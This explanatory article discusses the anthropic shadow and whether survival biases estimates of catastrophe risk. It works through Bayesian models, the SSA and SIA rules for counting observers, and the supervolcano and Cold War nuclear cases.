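# The anthropic shadow of catastrophes that leave survivors

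## What the anthropic shadow is, and two ways a catastrophe can be partly lethal

The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that we could not find in our record because they would have prevented our existence. The term also covers the bias that supposedly follows, where risk estimates based on that record are too low because the worst disasters are missing from it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named the idea in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) and applied it to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars.

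Definitions of the anthropic shadow usually assume an event that kills everyone. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Anthropic shadow*, for example, describes an event that destroys all present observers and stops any future ones from emerging. But many of the catastrophes people worry about might leave survivors. Calling such a catastrophe "partly lethal" can mean that it might kill everyone, as a supervolcano might have, or that it kills some people and leaves the rest, as a nuclear war in the last century could well have. These two meanings are easy to confuse, and whether the shadow applies depends on which one is meant.

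The shadow is an observation selection effect. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, introduces the subject with a fishing net. You catch a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, and wonder whether the pond holds any smaller ones. If small fish can slip through the net, you can't tell from the catch. The observer's existence filters data in the same way, because data can come only from places and times where someone exists to collect them. Every intelligent species will find that intelligent life evolved on its planet, however rarely that happens in the universe.

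### Bayes's rule and the rules for counting observers

Bayes's rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

Pr(H | E) = Pr(E | H) × Pr(H) ÷ Pr(E).

Pr(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, before you take the evidence into account. Pr(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Evidence therefore shifts belief towards the hypotheses that made it likely.

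It is harder to know how to reason when your evidence is that you exist, or that you are one particular observer and not another. Philosophers have proposed extra rules for such cases, and Bostrom's Incubator thought experiment illustrates two of them. A machine tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates one man, who has a black beard. On heads it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and the other with a white one. You wake up in the dark, knowing the set-up and that the machine created you. How probable is heads?

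The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from all actual observers in your reference class. Under SSA, the probability of heads is 1/2 while you are in the dark, the same as for any fair coin toss. When the light goes on, you see that you have a black beard. You were certain to have one if the coin landed tails but had only a 1/2 chance if it landed heads, so by Bayes's rule the probability of heads drops to 1/3.

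The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they predict. Heads creates two men and tails one, so under SIA you should put heads at 2/3 while you are still in the dark. Learning that your beard is black then brings you back to 1/2. Bostrom rejects SIA. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) repeats the common complaint that anyone who relies on SIA alone will strongly prefer theories that fill the universe with people, for that reason alone.

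The reference class is the group of observers from which you treat yourself as randomly drawn, and SSA gives no answer until you specify who belongs to it. Suppose the machine puts a rock in the second room instead of a white-bearded man. You could not have been the rock, so seeing that your beard is black tells you nothing about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. It is harder to decide whether a chimpanzee or a Neanderthal in the second room would belong to the class. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question, but they give only intuitive arguments for this and leave the formal theory for later.

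### The 2010 model

Ćirković and colleagues use only one of these tools, Bayes's rule. They do not mention SSA or SIA by name. Their simplest model considers a single very destructive event, on the scale of the Toba eruption in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, that may or may not have occurred within a fixed stretch of the past. P is the prior probability that it occurred. Q, the survival probability, is the chance that humanity survives if it occurs. The evidence is that we exist today.

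If the event did not happen, the model treats our existence as certain. If it did happen, our existence has probability Q. There are then two routes by which people could be here now: no catastrophe, with probability 1 − P, or a catastrophe that they survived, with probability P × Q. The probability that the catastrophe happened, given that we exist, is the second route's share of the total:

Pr(catastrophe | we exist) = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

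Suppose there are a thousand planets like Earth. In the paper, P is the chance of one Toba-scale event per million years of human evolution, set at 0.5, and Q is the chance that humans survive it, set at 0.1. With these values, the catastrophe strikes 500 planets, and people survive on 50 of them. Adding the 500 planets that were not struck gives 550 that still have people. The catastrophe is in the past of 50 of those, or 1 in 11, although its true chance was 1 in 2.

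The paper measures the gap with an overconfidence factor, η, which is the prior probability of the catastrophe divided by its probability given that we exist:

η = P ÷ [PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)] = (1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q.

With the values above, η is 0.5 divided by 1/11, or 5.5. Both the model and the number come from Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). He also points out that the probability given our existence can never exceed P, so in this model the distortion can only make the catastrophe seem less likely than it is.

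How large it is depends heavily on Q. The last column below gives the value that η approaches as the event becomes very rare.

| Survival probability Q | Probability of the catastrophe given that we exist, for P = 0.5 | η for P = 0.5 | η for a very rare event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50.5 | 100 |

A catastrophe that humanity had a 90 per cent chance of surviving produces a distortion of only about six per cent. A 50 per cent chance of extinction raises the distortion to a factor of 1.5, which is still smaller than the error in most estimates of geological risk. The distortion becomes alarmingly large only for events that would very probably have killed everyone.

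The effect of rarity is easier to see in the form η = P + (1 − P)/Q, which is an average of 1 and 1/Q weighted by P and 1 − P. When P is close to zero, nearly all the weight falls on 1/Q, so the factor approaches 10 for rare events with Q = 0.1. When the catastrophe is nearly inevitable, the distortion shrinks because most planets that still have people have been through it. With P = 0.9 and the same Q, η is only 1.9.

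As Q approaches 0, η grows without limit for any P below 1. At Q = 0 no inhabited planet has the event in its past, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should then have no confidence in an estimate of the risk based on history. Their main example is vacuum decay, a speculative collapse of empty space into a lower energy state that would destroy the Earth and much else. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators could not plausibly set off such a collapse, since cosmic rays of far higher energy had struck the Earth and Moon for 4.5 billion years without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody could have survived to observe such a collapse. They prefer the method in Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), which uses the ages of planets and the Earth's rather late formation to put an upper limit on the rate. By this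 method, vacuum decay should occur less than once in a billion years within the volume of the Milky Way.

η compares two probabilities for the same past event, one that ignores our existence and one that takes it into account. Ćirković and colleagues also read the 5.5 as the factor by which our initial estimate falls short of the actual probability. On that reading, the naive estimate, which takes the observed frequency of past events as the true rate, would be badly wrong. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) reproduces the arithmetic, 1/2 against 1/11, but rejects this interpretation, arguing that long survival is itself evidence of a low rate, which cancels the effect of the shadow.

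### A chance of killing everyone, or a certainty of killing some

In the single-event model, a catastrophe is partly lethal when Q is between 0 and 1, so it is uncertain whether anyone survives. The model has only two outcomes, survivors or no survivors, and does not track how many people survive.

The other way a catastrophe can be partly lethal is by reducing the number of observers. The observer ratio, r, measures this reduction. It is the number of observers at a given later date if the catastrophe happened, divided by the number if it did not. A war that was certain to leave survivors but also certain to halve the population permanently would have a Q of 1 and an r of 0.5.

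r and Q can differ in either direction, and r also depends on the date one picks. According to one hypothesis, which Ćirković himself calls speculative, Toba cut the human population to about 1,000 people. If so, r was tiny for the generation after the eruption. It could still be close to 1 today, if the survivors' descendants multiplied until there were as many people as there would have been without the eruption. Q depends instead on the risk of extinction in the meantime, and may have been low.

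For the halving war, Q = 1 in the 2010 formula, so the probability of the war given that we exist is P, and η is 1. Of the thousand planets, 500 have the war and all 500 still have people afterwards, so half of all inhabited planets have a war in their past, which matches the true chance. The same would hold if the war left one person in a thousand, provided that some survivors had descendants alive today. The loss of numbers matters only if we count people instead of planets. Bayes's rule applied to the bare fact that we exist gives no reason to do that, so any reason would have to come from a rule like SSA or SIA.

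*We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy*, a LessWrong post, nonetheless extends the bias to crises that stop short of extinction. A couple of phrases in the 2010 paper could be read as supporting this.

Both phrases belong to a more general model with N occasions for a disaster. On each occasion a disaster happens with probability α, and each disaster is lethal with probability β, which corresponds to 1 − Q. The chance that observers exist at the end is the chance that no lethal disaster happened. Ćirković and colleagues write this as a sum over the possible numbers of disasters, which simplifies to (1 − αβ)^N. For four occasions, with α and β both at 0.5, it is about 0.32.

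They call a disaster lethal "in a sufficiently generalized sense" and promise to discuss that sense later in the paper, but the later discussion turns to particular hazards and never defines it. They also say that, across a large collection of Earth-like planets, the probability of survival would translate into the "density of observers", and in a caption they describe the number of observers as declining when disasters become more frequent or more deadly. Thomas notes that in places they write as if the number of observers were the crucial feature.

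The mathematics does not support the broader reading. The model defines the existence of an observer as the absence of lethal disasters, so each planet either has observers or doesn't. A fall in the density of observers then most naturally means a fall in the share of planets that have any. No equation in the paper includes the number of observers on a planet, and no rule in it scales the bias by how many are lost. Anyone who wants η to depend on r has to add that assumption and justify it separately.

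A more modest generalisation of "lethal" does fit the formulas. In the 2007 version, Ćirković lets Q include the chance that a catastrophe leaves evolution on a path that still leads to humans. An impact a hundred million years ago that spared most animals but diverted the evolution of mammals would then count as lethal from our point of view, although it killed no observer. The 2010 paper adds that some catastrophes might make a planet unfit for observers for a long time afterwards, so recovery times also matter. Both cases still depend on whether observers like us exist at a given date, which is a yes-or-no question.

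### Which hazards the shadow is supposed to affect

Ćirković and colleagues expect the bias to lower estimates for hazards that meet three conditions: they could have destroyed our species or its predecessors, they are sufficiently uncertain, and estimates of their frequency rest largely on terrestrial records. Even this informal statement of the paper's scope excludes disasters that could have reduced the population but not destroyed it.

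The requirement about terrestrial records excludes many hazards. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole by surveying the solar neighbourhood, and that evidence does not depend on our having survived. Exploding stars are only partly excluded, since other galaxies like the Milky Way show how often they occur. For asteroids, telescopic searches now matter more than counting and dating craters, though craters still help to determine whether there is a population of dark objects that telescopes miss. Man-made dangers mostly fall outside the argument because the Earth's distant past contains little evidence about them. The paper names global nuclear war as an existential risk but does not model it.

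Supervolcanoes fit the conditions best. The evidence for past eruptions comes from the Earth's own calderas, ash and ice cores. Some researchers blame supervolcanism for the end-Permian extinction about 251 million years ago, which killed up to 96 per cent of non-bacterial species. Ćirković and colleagues describe Toba as perhaps the one existential catastrophe that almost happened.

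## The supervolcano case: whether eruptions that might have killed everyone bias the record

Suppose that eruptions on the scale of Toba usually kill everyone. Geologists estimate the rate of such eruptions by counting them over a long period and dividing by its length. Ćirković and colleagues expect this estimate to be too low. Thomas, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, argues that it will be about right, even though nobody could have found an eruption that killed everyone in the record.

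His argument rests on a simplified case he calls Supervolcano. One person is alive in each generation until life on Earth ends. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack, the nth person, knows Q but not P. He checks the geological record and finds that eruptions came before a fraction f of the generations so far. Thomas thinks that if n is large, Jack should be confident that P is close to f.

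### From a coin to a volcano

Thomas starts with an ordinary coin and changes one thing at a time until he reaches the volcano. In Ordinary Coin, Jacob flips a coin of unknown bias n times, and a fraction f of the flips land heads. If the chance of heads is p, the probability of this result is

Pr(F = f | P = p) = [n! ÷ ((fn)! × (n − fn)!)] × p^(fn) × (1 − p)^(n − fn).

This is highest when p equals f, and the peak gets narrower as n grows. As long as Jacob hasn't ruled out any bias in advance, enough flips will make him confident that the chance of heads is close to f.

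Barking Dog adds Jacob's dog, Gemma, who has a 1 − Q chance of barking each time she sees heads. She never barks. If Jacob didn't know how many heads there were, her silence would suggest that there were few, and so that the coin has a low chance of heads. But he has counted fn heads, and the chance that Gemma never barked at any of them is Q^(fn), whether the coin is fair or heavily biased. The whole argument depends on her silence giving him no more evidence about the coin once he knows the count.

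In The Martians, eruptions take the place of heads and fatal eruptions take the place of barks. Jill is the nth person on Mars, where nothing threatens anyone, and she studies the Earth's history. The mathematics is the same as with the dog, but the number of people who ever live now depends on the eruptions, which could matter. Suppose you know that you exist but not who you are, and the world may contain 10 people or 100. Learning that you are Jacob favours the smaller world by a factor of ten, since you had a 1 in 10 chance of being him there and a 1 in 100 chance in the larger world. So if a coin toss affects how many people there are, you can't match your belief to the coin's known chance both before and after learning who you are. Thomas would have you match the chance afterwards, when you are in a normal situation, and not worry about what to believe in the bizarre state of not knowing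 who you are. He expects this choice to be controversial, and someone who reasons by SSA may well reject it.

The last step is from Jill to Jack. Jill, unlike Jack, could have found a fatal eruption in the Earth's past. Thomas supposes that both know the value of Q, the full history of eruptions, that Jack and Jill both exist, and that they themselves are one of the two. The only relevant thing left for Jack to learn is that he is Jack. Whatever the eruption rate, he was equally likely to be Jack or Jill, so learning that he is Jack can't favour one rate over another. If Jill should believe that P is close to f, so should Jack.

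Bostrom introduces selection effects with a fishing net whose holes are too large to catch small fish. In the usual story, the size of the holes has nothing to do with the fish in the pond. Thomas instead imagines a net carefully designed to catch every fish in the pond. The large holes are then evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the net couldn't have caught one. He thinks our survival is like this second net, because a low rate of fatal eruptions makes it more likely that anyone is here to check.

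Thomas applies the same reasoning to the case where every eruption is fatal. Jack then knows without looking that there have been no eruptions, and Thomas thinks Jack should conclude that P is close to zero. The observed frequency of zero is probably still an underestimate, since the true rate can't be below zero. But estimating a coin's chance of heads as zero after 1,000 tails in a row would be the same kind of error, even though nobody's existence depends on the coin.

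### Why the two effects cancel

Thomas sums up his view in three claims. (A) Long survival is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare. (B) If you take survival as given, the observed frequency is evidence of a higher true rate. (C) The two effects cancel, so the record as a whole supports a true rate close to the observed one.

The second claim is where the anthropic shadow comes from. As in the single-event model, the expected frequency of eruptions on planets that still have people is PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ), which is lower than P. Setting this equal to the observed frequency f and solving for P gives

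f ÷ (Q + (1 − Q)f).

With Q = 0.1 and an observed frequency of 1/11, the formula gives 1/2. The correction multiplies the observed rate by 5.5, the same factor as in the 2010 paper.

Thomas calls stopping there base-rate neglect. A negative result from a reliable test should make a doctor more confident that a patient is healthy, but if the patient was almost certainly ill before the test, illness may still be likely. Similarly, before Jack looks at the record, he already knows that life has lasted for n generations, which is strong evidence that P is very low. The observed frequency then raises his estimate from close to zero. A longer history strengthens both effects, and his estimate still ends up near f.

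Thomas doesn't quantify the two effects, but a short history can illustrate them. Suppose there has been one eruption in 11 periods, Q is 0.1, and the true eruption rate per period is either 1/11 or 1/2.

| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 1/11 | Probability if the rate is 1/2 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 0.39 | 0.0014 | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that they survive | 0.099 | 0.386 | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
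| Both together | 0.039 | 0.00054 | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |
| One head in 11 flips of a coin | 0.386 | 0.0054 | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

Imagine 100,000 planets with a low eruption rate and 100,000 with a high one. After 11 periods, about 39,100 of the low-rate planets still have people, but only about 139 of the high-rate ones do. A history of exactly one eruption is more common among the inhabited high-rate planets: 54 of the 139 have one, compared with 3,855 of the 39,100 low-rate planets. Those proportions alone favour the high rate. But if every inhabited planet has the same population, 72 times as many people with this history live on low-rate planets.

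### The same result from the 2010 model

The model that Ćirković and colleagues use for a series of disasters, with its N occasions, disaster rate α and lethality β, leads to the same place. The probability that k disasters happen and observers still exist, written O, is

P(k, O | α, β) = C(N, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k occasions out of N. They assume that before we look at the record, every combination of α and β is equally likely, and then write down the joint probability of α and β given k and O. They don't go on to ask what this implies for the disaster rate α alone, but it takes only one more integration. Averaging over all values of β turns (1 − β)^k into 1/(k + 1). After rescaling so that the total probability is 1, the distribution for α is

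(N + 1) × C(N, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k).

(The scaling constant in their printed formula for the joint distribution is upside down, but this doesn't affect its shape.)

The result does not depend on how lethal the disasters are. It is the same distribution as for a coin that has landed heads k times in N flips, and it peaks at the naive estimate, k/N. Lethality has no effect because the formula treats survival as part of the evidence, whereas the single-event calculation takes it as given.

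For one disaster in 11 periods, the distribution peaks at 1/11, but its middle 95 per cent runs from about 0.02 to 0.38. A single eruption is very weak evidence about a rate, and a geologist would face the same uncertainty even if supervolcanoes had never hurt anyone.

Survival does provide evidence about lethality. With the same starting assumptions, the expected value of β falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one survived disaster and to 1/5 after three. Ćirković and colleagues themselves note that when the record contains many disasters, those disasters can't have been extremely severe.

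The cancellation is exact only if your prior beliefs about the rate and the lethality are independent. If you think frequent eruptions tend to be mild, then surviving several is evidence that they are mild, and so indirectly that they are frequent. This can raise your estimate of the rate above the naive one. But Jill, on Mars, should draw the same conclusion, so the effect doesn't come from Jack's inability to observe his own extinction.

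### Attempts to restore the shadow

Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) made much the same argument two years before Thomas's paper, using a change in the colour of the sky. On an imaginary planet whose sky is still blue, catastrophes never kill anyone, but each has some chance of turning the sky permanently green. Planets with blue skies have had fewer catastrophes than average, but their inhabitants shouldn't raise their estimates of how often catastrophes happen to compensate, because a blue sky is also more likely where catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel. Anyone who defends the anthropic shadow therefore has to explain why survival differs from a blue sky. Crisford considers two possible explanations.

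One argument is that you should treat your own existence as certain, since you could never have observed the alternative. On this view, survival is not evidence, and the formula f ÷ (Q + (1 − Q)f) still holds. Crisford objects with a game of Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000, the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive. If survival is not evidence of which gun you picked, you should have no preference between keeping it and switching for a second round. But someone who keeps the same gun has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while someone who switches must use the dangerous gun once and has about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

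In the comments on *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Jonas Moss at first defended the view that survival is no evidence about the risk. The example of switching guns changed his mind. He agreed that it's incoherent to take survival for granted when estimating a risk but not when deciding how to respond to it, though he remained uncomfortable with the idea that we could have observed our own non-existence.

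The other explanation depends on two assumptions that Ćirković and colleagues don't state: that there are a very large number of inhabited planets, and that your reference class (the observers you could have been) contains only observers at the same point in their planet's history as you. With so many planets, some will have observers at that point whatever the eruption rate. If you could only have been one of those observers, finding yourself among them is no evidence that the rate is low.

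The eruption example shows how much depends on the second assumption. Suppose there are a huge number of planets, all with the same eruption rate, which is either 1/11 or 1/2. Eruptions are the only threat, and every inhabited planet has the same population in every period. You live in the eleventh period, on a planet that has had one eruption.

| Rule and reference class | Odds between the two rates |
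|---|---|
| SIA | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |
| SSA, everyone who has lived up to the eleventh period | 13 to 1 for 1/11 |
| SSA, everyone who ever lives | 8 to 1 for 1/11 |
| SSA, only people in the eleventh period | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |

Only the narrowest class reverses the conclusion. In the middle two rows, support for the low rate is also below 50%, which Crisford attributes to the Doomsday Argument. This argument holds that humanity probably won't last very long, because if it did, we would be living unusually early in its history. When eruptions are rare, populations survive longer, so more people live in total and you had a smaller chance of being any particular one of them. Under SSA, this is evidence against the low rate.

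The narrow class is also hard to define outside a toy model. Crisford asks whether it should contain observers who live 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began there, or 100,000 years after their species acquired language. Bostrom himself rejects the Doomsday Argument because its conclusion depends too much on the choice of reference class, and by that standard we should reject the anthropic shadow too.

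In a forum discussion of Thomas's paper, a commenter named Trammell reached a similar rule by a different argument. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal prior probability, and the world lasts at most two years. If you find yourself in the second year, both SSA and SIA give the higher risk a probability of 5/14, or about 0.36. The strongest form of the shadow requires that probability to stay at 1/2, which would mean supposing that your year was picked at random first, and then a world with someone alive in that year. Trammell doubted that anyone accepts such a rule.

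Lukas Finnveden replied that SSA and SIA give different probabilities once there are two planets, about 0.385 under SSA and 0.357 under SIA. Trammell attributed this small difference to the Doomsday Argument, and Finnveden found that explanation persuasive. Finnveden also pointed out that the difference shrinks towards zero if the reference class includes many people whose numbers don't depend on the catastrophe.

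Another commenter, Will Howard, argued that the shadow could distort decisions even if Thomas was right about beliefs. In his example, you draw balls from a jar, putting each one back, and a red ball means extinction. After many rounds, you can either draw once more or accept a fixed 10 per cent chance of extinction. Suppose 20 per cent of the balls are red. Everyone who reaches the choice has seen no red balls, so they will all think the jar is safe and wrongly choose to draw again.

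Finnveden questioned the objection, and Howard withdrew it the next day after running a simulation. The mistake is to fix the contents of the jar in advance, when the player doesn't know them. Suppose that 1,000 people draw from jars with 20 per cent red balls and another 1,000 from jars with 2 per cent. After ten rounds, about 107 of the first group and 817 of the second are left. About 38 of these survivors will die if they all draw again, compared with about 92 if they all take the fixed risk. The few survivors with dangerous jars are badly misled, but drawing again is still the right policy for someone who can't tell which group they are in.

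Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends the shadow against the version of the cancellation argument that uses SIA. He accepts that SIA rules out extreme cases, such as a vacuum collapse every 10,000 years, but says it can cancel the shadow only if safer worlds exist, and they may not. Large impacts probably created the Moon and may have brought water to the Earth, so perhaps every habitable planet has to be in danger from them. Or safe worlds may exist but be rare. If 10,000 planets each have a 1 per cent chance of surviving and ten are perfectly safe, about 100 dangerous planets and ten safe ones will end up with people. Most observers will then live on planets that have been lucky. Turchin adds that some conditions, such as stars packed closely enough for life to spread between them, could make planets both more dangerous and more likely to have life. He suggests that a bias of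 perhaps a factor of ten could remain.

These are good reasons to think that a planet like ours might be dangerous, but they don't show that the cancellation fails. In the example with 10,010 planets, the odds in favour of a dangerous planet start at 1,000 to 1, and survival reduces them to 10 to 1. That takes full account of survival, and the odds still favour danger only because they started so high. The same would happen with a coin from a mint that made a thousand biased coins for every fair one. For supervolcanoes, we can also count non-fatal eruptions, and a long enough record of them would outweigh even a prior this lopsided, provided that the prior didn't rule out the lower rates altogether. For a catastrophe that nobody could survive, the only evidence from the past is that it hasn't happened, so the starting odds matter much more.

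## The nuclear war case: a catastrophe that would have left fewer people to look back

A nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have left survivors, some with descendants alive today. The survival probability Q was therefore close to 1, and the 2010 model gives almost no bias. Many people nonetheless think a selection effect helps to explain why the Cold War did not become a nuclear war. They argue that the more people a war had killed, the fewer there would be to look back on it, so we are more likely to find ourselves in a history without one.

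*Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology* (Reed, 2022) gives a detailed version of this argument, starting from four close calls. In 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs crashed in North Carolina. In 1962 most of the crew of a Soviet submarine off Cuba wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Captain Vasili Arkhipov refused. In 1980 a Titan II missile exploded in Arkansas and threw its nine-megaton warhead into the air. In 1995 Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to retaliate against what turned out to be a scientific rocket. If each incident had a 50 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through all four was 6.25 per cent.

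Reed assumes that there are many versions of the Earth. If there are enough of them, some will avoid nuclear war by luck. Some theists argue that the constants of physics suit life so well that someone must have chosen them, and a common reply uses the same reasoning, that if there are enough universes, some will suit life by chance. The Earths that avoid nuclear war will also have more people on them. Reed compares the Earths to two volcanic islands, one of which has just erupted. If 10 people live on that island and 20 on the other, half the islands have erupted but only a third of the people live on one that has.

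### How large the effect could be

Suppose that a war had a chance w of happening by now, and that a world with a war in its past has r times as many people today as a world without one. The share of people who see no war in their history is

(1 − w) ÷ ((1 − w) + wr).

This is Reed's island formula rewritten in terms of the observer ratio. Selection multiplies the odds of seeing a peaceful history by 1/r. If you divide w by the share of people who have a war in their past, you get (1 − w + wr) ÷ r, which is Ćirković and colleagues' formula for η with r in place of Q.

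If ten near misses each had a 25 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war every time would be 0.75 to the tenth power, or 5.6 per cent.

| Observer ratio r | Share of people who see no war |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 0.9 | 6.2% |
| 0.75 | 7.4% |
| 0.375 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 54% |
| 0.01 | 86% |

*We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* correctly states that any anthropic shadow grows with the severity of the crisis, but it grows slowly at first. A war that killed a quarter of humanity would make a peaceful history only slightly less surprising. Most people would find themselves in a peaceful history only if the war left fewer than about 6 in 100 people alive.

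Reed assumes a loss of 95 per cent, citing the collapse of infrastructure and a nuclear winter, in which smoke from the fires darkens and cools the Earth. Critics of the selection argument often argue that no nuclear war of the period could have killed more than about a quarter of humanity, or about a billion people in 1970. Each side had thousands of warheads, but many were aimed at weapons in rural areas, and these critics doubt that the famines afterwards would have been worse than the Second World War. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking gave a range of estimates for a US–Soviet exchange, with 300 to 500 million deaths as the lower part, roughly a tenth of the people alive in the 1980s. The secondary effects are very uncertain, and a severe nuclear winter could have made r much smaller than 0.75. But someone who thinks most people would have survived a war can't use selection to explain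 the peace.

The value of r also depends on how far the survivors would have rebuilt by now, as the 2013 blog post *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* points out, and on who counts as an observer. One reader, commenting on the forum version of Reed's paper, *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, argued for including only people who can think about anthropic reasoning. War would destroy university cities first, so it might reduce the number of such people tenfold while only halving the rest of the population. In the near-miss example, counting only these people would raise the share who see peace from 11 to 37 per cent. Reed was sceptical of the restriction, and it does seem arbitrary, since a farmer who survived a nuclear war would also know that it had happened.

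### What eighty years of peace are worth as evidence

Someone is alive whether or not the war happens, so even a small r creates a bias only under a rule like SSA or SIA. SSA creates no bias if there is only one Earth, because everyone on it today has the same history. A randomly chosen person then sees peace exactly when there was peace, no matter how much a war would have reduced the population.

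If there are many Earths, SIA takes population into account but also removes the bias. Suppose you start with even odds on whether the chance of war in each of the ten near misses was 25 per cent or 2 per cent. Out of 1,000 worlds, about 56 stay peaceful if the risk is 25 per cent and 817 if it is 2 per cent, so 14.5 times as many people have a history like ours if the risk is lower. The survivors of wars don't affect this comparison, because their history isn't like ours. SIA therefore gives odds of 14.5 to 1 for the lower risk whatever r is, the same as if you ignored selection. The same cancellation occurs in the supervolcano case. *Anthropics made easy?* likewise treats our survival as evidence that the Cold War was safe.

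The bias appears if you apply SSA to people alive now across many worlds with the same risk, because you then compare the shares of people who see peace rather than their numbers. With r = 0.75, 86 per cent of people see peace if the risk is low and 7.4 per cent if it is high, so the odds in favour of the low risk are 11.6 to 1 instead of 14.5 to 1. With r = 0.1, they are 2.6 to 1.

Reed doesn't work out how this affects an estimate of the yearly risk, but it follows from the same formula. If the risk is a small number λ per year, the chance of a war in T years is about λT. Without selection, the chance of observing peace is about 1 − λT. With selection, substituting λT for w gives a share of about 1 − rλT. So T years of peace count as only rT years of evidence. Eighty years count as 60 if r = 0.75 and as 8 if r = 0.1.

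The table shows how much this depends on the assumptions. In the third row, the reference class also contains 100 billion people who lived before the eight billion alive now.

| Rule and reference class | What 80 years count as, r = 0.75 | What 80 years count as, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 80 | 80 |
| SSA, one world | 80 | 80 |
| SSA, many worlds, everyone who has lived so far | 79 | 75 |
| SSA, many worlds, only people alive now | 60 | 8 |

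Adding the dead to the reference class nearly removes the effect, because a war in the last 80 years couldn't have changed how many people lived before it. The effect also requires the worlds to share one unknown risk. If half were safe and half dangerous, more of the people with peaceful histories would live in the safe ones, so a peaceful history would be evidence that your own world is safe. Reed's worlds are identical up to the first nuclear test in July 1945, which makes a shared risk at least plausible. But the effect still depends on believing in those worlds, accepting SSA and leaving almost everyone who has ever lived out of the reference class.

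Even then, the discount is largest for low risks. If r = 0.1, the 80 years count as 37 for a risk of 5 per cent a year, compared with about 8 for a very low risk. Selection weakens the evidence against a high risk by at most a factor of 1/r, while each further year of peace makes a high risk less credible.

Reed denies that the argument needs SSA. Reed says it relies on a weaker principle, which describes how probable our position is for observers like us but makes no predictions. A commenter doubted that description and prediction could be separated, because if our present observations are probable on anthropic grounds, we should expect our future ones to be probable on the same grounds. Reed conceded that the distinction might not work.

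Reed also claims that the historical record will always make nuclear deterrence look effective, whether or not it is. This isn't true of a war that leaves survivors, even on Reed's own figures. If 95 per cent of worlds have had a war that killed 95 per cent of people, 51 per cent of the people alive now see no war in their past, and the other 49 per cent can see that deterrence failed.

Crisford, whose blue-sky example supports the cancellation argument, objected in a comment on the forum post that a long peace is strong evidence of a low risk. Reed replied that if there are arbitrarily many worlds, some were bound to stay peaceful. But that would be true whatever the risk was. If enough people flip coins, someone will get ten heads in a row, and that person still has reason to suspect that the coin is biased.

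### Whether selection explains the peace

*Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* raises another objection, that if we may explain the absence of a nuclear war by our existence, we may explain any fact we know in the same way. For example, George VI had five siblings. Suppose someone asks why he didn't have six, and you answer that if he had, you wouldn't be here. This sounds silly, but you know that he had exactly five, and a person with exactly your knowledge couldn't exist in a world where he had six.

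One commenter replied with a thought experiment in which 101 people sit in dark rooms. The organisers put 100 of them in a group called "no WW3" and one in a group called "WW3". They then toss a coin to decide whether to clone a sibling for the king, and tell everyone the result. If you hear that there is no clone, you know something you couldn't have known in a world with one. But the odds that you are in the "WW3" group are still 1 to 100, because they depend on the sizes of the groups and not on whether the king has a sibling.

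This is a good answer to the charge that the two cases are alike. A sixth royal sibling would have left the world's population more or less unchanged, so r is 1 and the formula gives no effect. But as the commenter acknowledged, the experiment doesn't show that we may treat ourselves as people assigned to rooms, and supporters of SSA and SIA disagree about whether we may.

The post's better argument starts from what we want from an explanation. Someone puzzled by the long peace may want to know whether it was a coincidence, or whether they had overestimated the danger and should correct their view of international politics. Selection doesn't help with either question. If a sprinkler soaks you and you ask why you are wet, it is true but useless to reply that you wouldn't have asked if you were dry.

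Another commenter imagined Martian historians asking how the Earth avoided blowing itself up. They can't answer that they wouldn't be here to ask if it had, and the reason something happened shouldn't depend on who asks. A third replied that most observers will find their own planet intact even if most planets blow up, so you should be surprised by peace on another planet but not on your own. The first commenter answered that this confuses two probabilities, because knowing now that there was no war doesn't change how likely one was in 1950.

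If a nuclear war would kill only some people, peace is almost as surprising to a person on Earth as to an outside observer. In the near-miss example, a Martian who looks at one Earth has a 5.6 per cent chance of seeing peace, while a randomly chosen person living on one of the Earths has a 7.4 per cent chance if r = 0.75.

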